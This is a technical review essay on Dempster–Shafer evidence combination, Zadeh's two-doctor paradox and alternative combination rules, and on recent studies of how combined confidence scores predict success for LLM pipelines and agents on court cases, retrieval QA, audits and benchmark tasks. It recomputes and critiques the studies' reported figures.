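Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, gives the example of a witness, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9 and reports that a branch has fallen on a car. If she is reliable, a branch fell, but one may have fallen even if she isn't. Her report justifies a belief of 0.9 that a branch fell and a belief of 0 that none did, because an unreliable report is not evidence for the opposite. Belief in this sense is the probability that the evidence proves the claim, which can be lower than the probability that the claim is true.

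### Dempster's rule and the two fraud checks

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the overlap of the two sets. If the sets don't overlap, the product counts as conflict. The rule adds up the conflict, K, discards it, and divides everything else by 1 − K so that the total is 1 again:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over every B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K).

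The table applies the rule to the two fraud checks, each with 0.70 on "genuine". The result depends on where the remaining 0.30 goes.

| | Remaining 0.30 on "don't know" | Remaining 0.30 on "not genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 | genuine | genuine |
| 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, twice | genuine | conflict |
| 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | don't know | not genuine |
| Conflict K | 0 | 0.42 |
| Belief in "genuine" | 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.84 |
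| Plausibility of "genuine" | 1 | 0.84 |

Bayes' rule with even prior odds also gave 0.84. When all the mass is on single possibilities, Dempster's rule multiplies and rescales in the same way as Bayes' rule with an even prior. The conflict of 0.42 corresponds to the 42 cases in 100 where the checks disagree.

The 0.91 is correct if each check works properly in 70% of cases and provides no information in the rest, since at least one of two independent checks then works in 91% of cases. It is too high if each check only gives the right verdict 70% of the time. For example, a check might work properly in 40% of cases and guess in the other 60%, getting half of those right. Its mass on "genuine" should then be 0.40. Two such checks give a belief of 0.64 and a plausibility of 1, and the Bayesian 0.84 lies between them. A developer who uses the 0.70 accuracy as the mass on "genuine" and assigns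 the rest to "don't know" counts the lucky guesses as evidence.

### What the "don't know" mass adds

A mass function can show whether the agent's 0.80 on "the clause covers this item" comes from hundreds of similar cases or from one vague sentence, which a single probability can't. The similar cases would put 0.80 on "covers" and 0.20 on "doesn't cover", while the vague sentence might put 0.60 on "covers" and 0.40 on "don't know". Belief and plausibility for "covers" are both 0.80 in the first case, but in the second, belief is 0.60 and plausibility is 1. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, describes this as a difference between the balance of the evidence and its weight.

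The mass function also separates conflict from a lack of evidence. Suppose one fraud check assigns 0.70 to "genuine", another assigns 0.70 to "not genuine", and both leave 0.30 on "don't know". Dempster's rule gives 0.41 to each verdict and 0.18 to "don't know". If the shop had run no checks, "don't know" would have a mass of 1. The manager should probably investigate the disagreement in the first case and order a check in the second.

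To make a decision, many systems convert the masses into a pignistic probability, which divides the "don't know" mass equally among the possibilities. Both versions of the clause judgement then become 0.80, and both the conflicting checks and the missing checks become 0.50. A pipeline that passes on only this probability loses these distinctions.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979 and returned to the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour, and the other puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. They share only the tumour diagnosis, and the product of their masses on it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All other combinations conflict, so the total conflict K is 0.9999, and the combined mass on the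 tumour is 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1.

Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, but the combined result makes it certain. *DSmT* points out that the size of the small masses makes no difference. The result would still be 1 if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million.

Bayes' rule with an even prior gives the same answer, because a zero from either doctor rules a diagnosis out. If each doctor moved 0.01 of probability from the favoured diagnosis to the one they had excluded, the tumour's share would fall from 1 to 0.005, and meningitis and concussion would get about 0.50 each.

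Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to "don't know" instead of discarding it. This assigns 0.0001 to the tumour and 0.9999 to "don't know", which avoids the false certainty. But it also loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely, because each diagnosis now has a pignistic probability of about one-third.

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model leaves the conflict on the empty set. A large mass there may mean that the sources contradict each other or that the true diagnosis isn't on the list. For decisions, however, the model rescales the remaining mass, and the tumour again gets a probability of 1. The mass on the empty set is therefore a useful warning only if somebody checks it before making the decision. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets blames much of the confusion in the literature on people calling several different models "Dempster–Shafer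 theory".

Another reply is that Dempster's rule assumes fully reliable sources, and the two doctors can't both be fully reliable. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) makes this point and describes discounting, which reduces each source's masses according to its reliability before combining them. The formula in *Theory of belief functions* (Martin, 2010) multiplies every mass by the reliability α and moves the remainder to "don't know". With α = 0.90 for both doctors, meningitis and concussion each get 0.47 and the tumour gets 0.01. Even with α = 0.99, the tumour gets only 0.015.

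*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory determines in advance whether to trust the rule's result, and that discounting cannot solve all the rule's problems beforehand. This objection is fair if an analyst discounts sources only after seeing a strange result, but weaker if the reliabilities come from the doctors' past records.

Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the inputs were at fault, and *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistical software package, develops this argument. Because neither doctor gives any mass to the other's main diagnosis, the guide treats them as reasoning about different lists of diseases and assumes only that at least one of them is right. This puts a mass of 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of 0.02. *DSmT* replies that Haenni solved a modified version of Zadeh's example.

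*An Introduction to the DSm Theory* argues for changing the rule rather than the inputs. One rule it supports divides each conflict between the diagnoses that caused it, in proportion to their masses.

| Treatment | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Other mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "don't know" |
| Transferable belief model | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
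| 10% discount, then Dempster's rule | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on "don't know" |
| At least one doctor is right | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.02 on other pairs |
| Conflict divided in proportion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | none |

*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) proposes possibility theory instead and assesses each diagnosis separately for each doctor. It gives the tumour both a possibility and a necessity of 0.01. In the standard theory, a claim with a necessity above 0 must have a possibility of 1, so these values are valid only in the paper's extended version. The paper leaves open how to combine the two doctors' opinions.

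The replies assume different explanations for the disagreement: a doctor may be unreliable, the list may be incomplete, or each doctor may have considered only part of the list. The two mass functions don't show which explanation is right. Milan Daniel, a belief-function researcher, writes that people often misunderstand how the independence of the inputs, the reliability of their sources and the conflicts between them affect the combination of beliefs.

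### Saturation

Dempster's rule can also produce near-certainty when there is no conflict. Suppose twenty sources each put 0.30 on "genuine" and 0.70 on "don't know". The combined belief in "genuine" is 1 − 0.70²⁰ = 0.9992. If the sources are independent, this is reasonable, since it would be surprising if all twenty were unreliable. If all twenty repeat the same database record, belief should still be 0.30. The same double counting affects Bayes' rule, and a large "don't know" mass in each source doesn't prevent it.

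The "don't know" mass also shrinks when sources disagree. If eleven of the twenty support "genuine" and nine support "not genuine", the result is 0.67 for "genuine", 0.32 for "not genuine" and 0.01 for "don't know". The conflict K is 0.94, but the rule removes it by rescaling. A manager who saw only the combined masses might conclude that the shop knew a lot about this customer, when the evidence was almost evenly divided.

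Shafer handles dependence by representing the shared source of error explicitly. If Betty and another witness both report hearing a burglar, they may both have heard a dog. Shafer therefore treats the possible dog as a separate item of evidence, alongside the reliability of each witness.

The same method works for two fraud checks that read the same database record. Suppose the record is reliable with probability 0.80, and each check reads it reliably with probability 0.875. Each check alone then supports "genuine" with a mass of 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. Together they support it with a mass of 0.80 × (1 − 0.125²) = 0.79, rather than the 0.91 they would give if they were independent. Belief can't exceed 0.80, however many checks the shop adds.

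### A test on human rights cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested Dempster–Shafer and Bayesian combination on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Saka works at JudicialMind, which may have a commercial interest in such tools. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Cases averaged about 20–25 paragraphs of facts, and the pipeline treated each paragraph as a separate piece of evidence.

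Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read 200 cases, half of which had violations. Each gave one probability for the whole case and a score from 0 to 1 for every paragraph. Saka then combined the paragraph scores using the full pipeline and, as a control, a simple mean. A third reader used only word frequencies learned from 9,000 other cases.

| Method | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | ECE, Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
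|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the whole case | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Paragraph scores, combined by the pipeline | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |
| Paragraph scores, averaged | not reported | not reported | 0.160 | 0.125 |

The pipeline didn't improve discrimination, and it made calibration much worse. Its AUROC was slightly lower for both models, although with only 200 cases the confidence intervals overlapped. The word-frequency reader reached an AUROC of 0.831 with the pipeline and 0.837 with a simple mean, so ranking these cases about as well didn't require a language model or a complicated rule. The mean used the same paragraph scores and stayed much better calibrated, so the rise in ECE must come from the combination step.

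It is less clear which part of that step caused the rise in ECE. Saka attributes the rise to Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer combination together, but according to an appendix, the Dempster–Shafer results appear only in a separate test with the word-frequency reader. The rise is therefore weak evidence against Dempster–Shafer theory in particular.

### Checking the Bayesian formula

Saka's explanation is a prior mismatch. In the training cases, 89.8% had violations, and Saka argues that using this prior on a balanced sample pushed the predictions towards "violation". The printed formula does the opposite. With b = 0.898 and a score p for each paragraph, it is

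posterior odds = b/(1 − b) × product over all paragraphs of {[p/(1 − p)] / [b/(1 − b)]}.

The prior odds of a violation are 0.898/0.102 = 8.80. A neutral score of 0.50 has odds of 1, so its likelihood ratio is 1/8.80 = 0.114, which is strong evidence against a violation. The probability of a violation is 0.50 after one paragraph with this score, 0.10 after two, 0.013 after three, and about one in 10¹⁸ after twenty.

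Other results in the paper agree with the formula. In one case where the Court found a violation, Opus 4.8 gave nine paragraphs scores from 0.56 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.79. The formula gives a probability of 0.121, the same value Saka reports. In a later test, the same kind of calculation gave 96% of cases a probability that rounded to 0.000. The ECE of about 0.46 doesn't show whether predictions were near 0 or near 1, because half the sample had violations and either extreme would produce an ECE near 0.50.

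The prior mismatch pushes predictions towards "no violation". The formula assumes that every paragraph score already includes the 89.8% prior, and divides that prior out each time. But the models were told to use the whole range from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.50 probably meant only that the paragraph was neutral.

Correcting the prior would not be enough, because even with an even prior throughout, the nine paragraphs in the example would give a probability above 0.999999. They all describe a single dispute, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Saka's partial solution is to raise each likelihood ratio to the power 1/√n, where n is the number of paragraphs. In the example this gives 0.69, close to the 0.70 that Opus 4.8 gave the whole case.

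### The failure on long chains

Saka tested Dempster's rule on all 1,000 cases, using the word-frequency reader and a "don't know" mass of 0.25 for every paragraph. The rule's AUROC was 0.541, barely better than chance, compared with 0.834 for the mean, 0.820 for belief propagation (a network method that weakens overlapping evidence) and 0.817 for Bayesian odds. The Bayesian figure must come from a different version of the calculation than the one that gave 96% of cases a probability of zero. Nine in ten cases had violations, so those zeros would have produced a Brier score above 0.85, but Saka reports 0.222.

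Saturation is a plausible cause of the poor ranking. Suppose each paragraph has a score of 0.90, so the other 0.75 of its mass is split into 0.675 for "violation" and 0.075 for "no violation". After combining twenty such paragraphs, belief in a violation is within one billionth of 1. Cases with somewhat different scores end up with almost the same belief, which makes them hard to rank.

Saka also found that the method was wrong on about three-quarters of the few cases where it gave a single answer. These answers came from the pipeline's last stage, conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible outcomes. It uses labelled cases to choose thresholds so that the set contains the true outcome at a target rate, such as 90%. The system gives an answer if the set has only one outcome, and a person reviews the case if it has both.

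Saturation alone doesn't explain these errors, because always answering "violation" would have been right on 89.8% of the cases. More likely, nearly all the scores were close to 1, so the conformal stage sent most cases to review and answered "no violation" on the few with the lowest scores. If the scores carried almost no information, most of those few cases would have been violations, like the rest. Dempster's rule would still be useless here, but the error rate would partly reflect how the last stage handled the imbalance between outcomes.

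### Triage after removing Dempster–Shafer

Saka removed Dempster's rule and tested whether the rest of the pipeline could decide which cases needed human review. On the balanced sample, with a 90% target, the remaining pipeline sent about 87% of would-be errors to a person, compared with 68% when the conformal stage used the models' own probabilities for whole cases.

| | Cases decided automatically | Wrong and unreviewed, share of all cases | Errors among automatic decisions |
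|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, whole-case probability | 50.6% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Opus 4.8, pipeline | 21.5% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, whole-case probability | 59.3% | 7.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, pipeline | 21.6% | 4.3% | 20% |

The last column divides the unreviewed errors by the automatic decisions. Saka calls the pipeline safer because fewer errors escaped review, but fewer escaped because the pipeline decided far fewer cases automatically, and those decisions were less accurate.

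Saka got better results by weakening the likelihood ratios as described above, recalibrating the scores, and setting separate thresholds for the two outcomes. On the full 1,000 cases, with a target accuracy of 95%, this tuned system decided 14% of cases automatically and was right on 96.8% of them, so 0.5% of all cases were decided wrongly without review. The untuned baseline decided 29% of cases and was right on 85.9% of them, which is worse than always answering "violation".

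The combination rule probably contributed little to the improvement. Saka describes the simple mean as an equally defensible score for the tuned system, and the language models scored too few cases to be included in this test. The system also missed the accuracy target for one answer, "no violation", in 46% of the random splits of the data, because there were too few such cases to set a reliable threshold.

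### Systems that keep conflict visible

Dempster's rule did badly in a second recent test, but a modified version did much better. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, built a system for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads each of five passages and scores how strongly it supports each candidate answer. If there are M candidates and a passage's scores add up to E, an answer with score e gets a mass of e/(E + M), and "don't know" gets M/(E + M). For example, if a passage gives one candidate a score of 18 and the only other candidate 0, the first gets 0.90 and "don't know" gets 0.10.

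When combining passages, EvidentialRAG transfers part of the conflict to "don't know":

combined "don't know" mass = m₁(don't know) × m₂(don't know) + λK.

With λ = 1, this is Yager's rule. The default is λ = 0.6. A larger model answers directly if the final "don't know" mass is below 0.35, explains the disagreement between sources if it is from 0.35 to 0.65, and declines to answer if it is higher.

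Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha compared the rules on CRAG benchmark questions whose retrieved documents were ambiguous or contradictory. Hallucination here means making at least one factual statement the evidence doesn't support.

| Rule | Responses with a hallucination | Conflicts explained properly | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 45.6% | 31.2% | 0.195 |
| λ = 0.6 | 34.8% | 51.2% | 0.122 |
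| λ = 1 (Yager's rule) | 35.2% | 49.8% | 0.128 |

Keeping the conflict matters, but the choice between λ = 0.6 and λ = 1 makes little difference. With Dempster's rule, the system was no better than Corrective RAG, an existing method that checks the quality of retrieved documents and had a hallucination rate of 45.3%. Some of EvidentialRAG's gain came from declining to give a definite answer more often than Corrective RAG (39% of the time against 25%). On MuSiQue, a benchmark without deliberate conflicts, EvidentialRAG declined less often than Corrective RAG (5.2% against 12.5%) and was almost as accurate.

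One weakness is that, unlike with Dempster's rule, the result depends on the order of the passages. Suppose two passages support answer A and one supports answer B, each with a mass of 0.90. In the order A, B, A, the final "don't know" mass is 0.19, so the system answers directly. In the order A, A, B, it is 0.54, so the system explains the disagreement. Combining all the passages before transferring any conflict would remove this dependence.

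*Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps Dempster's rule but reports the conflict separately. Its system, UMAR, predicts whether a US company will have to restate its accounts within two years. Three components estimate the risk from management's written report, the financial ratios and the auditor's notes on difficult matters. If the conflict K between any two components exceeds 0.3, the system flags the company for human review.

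UMAR had an AUROC of 0.782 and an ECE of 0.052 on 640 company reports from 2023. Replacing Dempster's rule with a plain average gave 0.758 and 0.081. This result is better than in the court cases, perhaps because there were only three sources and they used different kinds of data. But if the test had the overall restatement rate of 8.2%, it would contain only about 50 restatements, so the 0.024 difference in AUROC could easily be chance.

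Wang and colleagues also looked at patterns of agreement across all 3,200 reports. Companies restated their accounts in 52% of cases where all three components indicated high risk and 5% of cases where all three indicated low risk. When only the auditor's notes indicated high risk, the restatement rate was 25%. These patterns are useful to an auditor, but they come from the separate estimates and don't require Dempster's rule. Wang and colleagues report no results for the conflict flag.

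The flag is unlikely to go off often. UMAR calculates the "don't know" mass from the entropy of each component's probability, so the mass is 1 at a probability of 0.50 and falls to 0 at probabilities of 0 and 1. If one component gives a risk of 0.90 and another gives 0.10, K is only about 0.23. They would have to give roughly 0.92 and 0.08 for K to reach the threshold. Calibrated estimates should rarely be as high as 0.92, because even unanimous warnings are right only about half the time.

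Calculating ignorance from the probability also defeats the purpose of representing it separately. A component with data on hundreds of similar companies, half of which restated their accounts, gets the same "don't know" mass as one with no relevant evidence.

Kamelhar (2026) designed *GSAR* to check reports by groups of agents that investigate computer failures, and decided against using the full theory mainly because tool results from the same investigation are not independent. For example, a log entry and an alert may both come from one faulty sensor. Kamelhar also considered the full calculation impractical at this scale. It is impractical for long lists of possibilities, since twenty possibilities have more than a million subsets, but it is easy when each source supports only single answers or "don't know", as in EvidentialRAG.

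GSAR instead asks a language model to sort a report's claims into supported, unsupported, contradicted and complementary, where a complementary claim offers a different but compatible perspective. Each claim has a weight that depends on its type of evidence, so a tool result counts for more than an inference. The score is

(supported + complementary) / (supported + complementary + unsupported + ρ × contradicted).

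The system sends the report on if the score is at least 0.80, rewrites the summary if the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, and investigates again if the score is lower. On claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, setting ρ to 0 instead of the default 0.5 raised the average score with every judge model. Kamelhar takes this as evidence that the penalty stops contradictions from inflating the score.

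But the penalty is weak, because ρ can't exceed 1. A contradicted claim therefore never lowers the score more than an unsupported claim of the same weight, and at the default ρ it lowers the score less. A report with four supported claims and one contradicted claim, all equally weighted, scores 4/4.5 = 0.89, so the system sends it on unchanged. The judge lists contradictions separately, though, and an operator who reads that list can still find the problem.

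## How well combined confidence matches the success of AI agents

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so a test on fixed documents, such as the court cases, can't show how well combined confidence predicts whether an agent will complete its task. Lin and colleagues tested this prediction on agents. In their first experiment, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could take up to six steps, and most runs took three. At each step it stated its confidence in that step and, separately, the probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

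Lin and colleagues compared five forecasts of success at all 954 steps. One of them used the total length of the run, which nobody knows while the run is in progress. The other four were:

- The agent's stated probability that its final answer would be right.
- The same probability after recalibration, which uses runs with known outcomes to replace each stated figure with the success rate observed near it.
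- The running product of the step confidences so far.
- A baseline that knows only the number of the current step.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Running product | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

A constant forecast of 0.626, the average outcome over the 954 steps, would have had a Brier score of 0.234, which is better than the agent's stated forecast. Of the four, the running product ranked the runs best, though its AUROC of 0.63 is still weak. It was the only one whose advantage over the step number survived a correction for multiple comparisons.

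The running product also includes only the steps already taken. After the first of three steps, it equals the confidence in that step, although the agent could still fail in the other two. The product started far above the success rate and ended below it.

### From underconfidence to overconfidence

The overall ECE hides a drift in the agent's stated forecast. A positive gap in the table means that the agent was overconfident.

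| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated probability | Actual success rate | Gap, in percentage points | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

Most long runs failed. The agent succeeded in 77% of the runs that took exactly three steps, but in only 2 of the 15 that reached a sixth step. It lowered its forecast of success after step 3, but not nearly enough.

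Recalibration reduced the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late steps miscalibrated, because it adjusts a stated 0.60 the same way at step 2 and step 5. Steps 4 to 6 make up only a tenth of the data, so their errors hardly affect the overall ECE. A monitor deciding whether to stop a struggling agent would rely on the confidence at these late steps.

Lin and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same questions and prompts. Gemini answered more questions correctly (71.7%) but was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248 for its stated forecast. It was overconfident at every step. Its runs were so short and similar in length that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. The stated forecast and the running product both ranked runs significantly better than the step number, but their ECEs were more than 0.2 higher.

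### Multiplying overconfident steps

The second experiment tested multiplication on chains whose steps had known right answers. Each chain had four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems from GSM8K or general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and succeeded only if Qwen2.5-32B got all four right. The model answered the questions either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains for each arrangement.

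| Questions | Step accuracy | Step ECE | All four right | ECE of the product | ECE of a learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one conversation | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| GSM8K, separate | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| TriviaQA, one conversation | 0.740 | 0.159 | 0.293 | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 0.730 | 0.203 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.175 |

The model's average confidence in a single answer was 90–98%, but only 73–79% of its answers were right. Multiplying the confidences across each chain gave an average predicted success rate of 65–91%, but only 29–42% of chains succeeded. In every case, the calibration error was more than twice as large for whole chains as for single answers.

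The product rule would have worked well with accurate inputs. Raising the step accuracy to the fourth power gives 0.39 for separate GSM8K questions (the actual success rate was 0.38), 0.30 for TriviaQA in one conversation (actual 0.29) and 0.28 for TriviaQA in separate ones (actual 0.29). Only GSM8K in one conversation showed any sign of correlated errors, and the evidence was weak. The correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. In that condition, the true step accuracies multiply to 0.37, the chains succeeded 42% of the time, and the reported confidences multiplied to 0.84 on average. Correlation may account for the difference between 0.37 and 0.42, but the much larger difference between 0.37 and 0.84 comes from overconfidence.

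Lin and colleagues didn't test the weakest-link rule on these chains, but it could not have reduced the average overestimate. The lowest of four confidences is never smaller than their product, and the product was already too high.

These chains are much simpler than real agent runs. No question depended on an earlier answer, so an early mistake couldn't cause a later one.

### Long household tasks

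The third experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, with up to 50 steps per attempt. It succeeded in 51.4% of the attempts. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many actions remain from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it didn't increase that number.

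Multiplying the agent's success rates at each of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of getting all 20 right. Of the runs that lasted 20 steps, 62.2% had no wrong step. The product was 13.2 percentage points too low because steps tended to succeed or fail together. By step 50, the product was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%.

These figures also limit what the weakest-link rule, which reports the lowest of the 20 success rates, could have given at step 20. The lowest rate can't be below the joint probability, 0.622. The product of the rates is 0.490, so the lowest also can't be above the twentieth root of 0.490, about 0.965, because 20 higher rates would have a larger product. The rule therefore couldn't have understated the joint probability, but could have overstated it by up to 0.34.

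That calculation uses measured success rates, which an agent doesn't have while it is working. The confidences the agent stated were too low on average, unlike those in the question chains. In the first ten steps, they averaged 0.225 below the actual success rate, so their average was at most 0.775. Multiplying ten confidences of 0.775 gives only 0.08.

The stated confidences were also a poor guide to where the mistake was. At the first wrong step of a run, the agent's average confidence was 0.856, higher than its average for the first ten steps. A rule that selects the least confident step would often have selected a different step.

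About 68 of the 311 runs without a wrong step must have failed, since the agent succeeded in 263 runs altogether and only about 20 of those included a wrong step. An action that achieves nothing counts as right under this definition, but it still uses up one of the 50 steps. Wasted steps also explain why recovery seldom helped. In 60% of the 201 runs with a wrong step, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of the 201 runs succeeded.

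Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded in 31.7% of 416 attempts. They again scored each forecast against whether the whole task succeeded.

| Forecast | ECE, Qwen | AUROC, Qwen | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
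| Running product | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

The step number did better than the agent's stated forecast on every measure, because failing runs continue towards the limit while successful ones end early. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed.

Recalibration gave Llama an almost perfect ECE by making its forecast constant. The outcome was success at 11% of all steps across all runs, and the recalibrated forecast had the same Brier score as always answering 0.11. This useless forecast would rank best of the four if judged by ECE alone.

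Overconfidence in the stated forecast increased towards the end of the run with every model and task.

| Task and model | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.301 | +0.832 |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps. The long runs all used small open-weight models, so it is unclear how far the ALFWorld results apply to the strongest current agents.

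### Minimum, mean, product and last step compared

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares four ways of combining the same step confidences. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, were tested on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and REAL (11 simulated websites). Each model attempted about 100 tasks per benchmark with each of three prompts. The table averages the five models' results for the simplest prompt, which asks the agent to state and explain its confidence after each action.

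| Rule | AUROC, WebShop | ECE, WebShop | AUROC, ALFWorld | Brier score, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

The product seems well calibrated on WebShop mainly because the agents usually failed there. They completed 20% of the tasks on average, so forecasting zero for every task would have given an ECE of 0.20, not much worse than the product's and better than the minimum's. On ALFWorld, where they completed 61%, the product had the worst Brier score. The minimum had the best, but always forecasting each model's success rate would have done equally well.

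The product's high AUROC on ALFWorld is also weak evidence that the agents' confidence was informative. When Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, the product's AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.909 for the real confidences. Run length alone gave 0.957. Failed runs are longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result, whatever the numbers represent. On WebShop, the real confidences did somewhat better than random ones (0.781 against 0.712).

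This result depends on what "product" means. Matsnev defines it as a geometric mean, the T-th root of the product for a run of T steps. The root removes the effect of length, so runs of ten and forty steps both score 0.90 if every step has a confidence of 0.90. Their plain products are 0.35 and 0.015.

The figures in the table, however, are almost certainly for the plain product. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 57.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, and the random scores had an ECE of 0.565, so those scores must have been close to zero. The product of many random numbers would be that low, but their geometric mean would be around 0.38. A developer who followed the printed formula would therefore get different results.

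On REAL, none of the four rules ranked GPT-5.1's runs well with the simplest prompt, and AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. With a prompt that also asked how clearly the user had specified the task, AUROC rose to 0.86 for the mean, 0.81 for the minimum and 0.66 for the product. GPT-5.1 completed only 19% of the tasks with that prompt, so these figures are based on few successes. They still illustrate Matsnev's warning that the choice of rule can matter more than the method of measuring confidence.

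### Combining token probabilities across turns

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) derives confidence from token probabilities instead of the agent's own statements. Five models attempted tasks from BFCL-v4, which tests sequences of tool calls, and from the airline, telecom and retail parts of τ²-bench. One of the scores for each turn was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the agent's action. Bouchard and Chauhan then combined the scores across turns in several ways, but did not multiply them.

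The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. It also includes two alternatives. One shows the model a transcript of its run, asks whether it succeeded, and uses the probability the model gives to "True". The other counts turns and predicts success for shorter runs.

| Score | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
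| Minimum | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Last turn | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Model's verdict on the whole run | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Number of turns | not reported | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Counting turns worked better than any of the four combinations of token probabilities on all three τ²-bench datasets. The mean was below 0.5 on airline and telecom tasks, so higher confidence was associated with failure on those tasks.

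A rule that works in one setting can mislead in another. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. A company that chose the minimum after testing it on retail requests would have sent the wrong telecom requests for review. Some of the variation is chance, since the airline dataset has only 50 tasks and some models succeeded in very few of them. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, but only 21 were clearly below it.

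Token probabilities were also far too high to use as probabilities of success. On BFCL-v4, gpt-oss-20b completed 5% of the tasks, and the mean of its turn scores had an expected calibration error of 0.89. Bouchard and Chauhan report no calibration results for the minimum, first-turn or last-turn score.

They also ran each task three more times and compared the runs. For each model and dataset, they took the best score of each type. The average AUROC was 0.705 for agreement between the actions in different runs, 0.691 for the model's own judgement, and 0.628 for token probabilities. Token probabilities did worst of these three even though there were more variants of them to choose from.

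Agreement between runs, like agreement between any correlated sources, can make an agent look reliable when it is repeating the same mistake. When a separate model compared pairs of τ²-bench runs, it judged the outcomes to be the same in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded and 40% of pairs where both failed.

### Checking each step or the whole answer

Another option is to estimate confidence in the complete answer directly, without combining scores from each step. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared this with checking each step and flagging the answer if any step looked bad. The second method is a weakest-link rule, because the least confident step decides the result.

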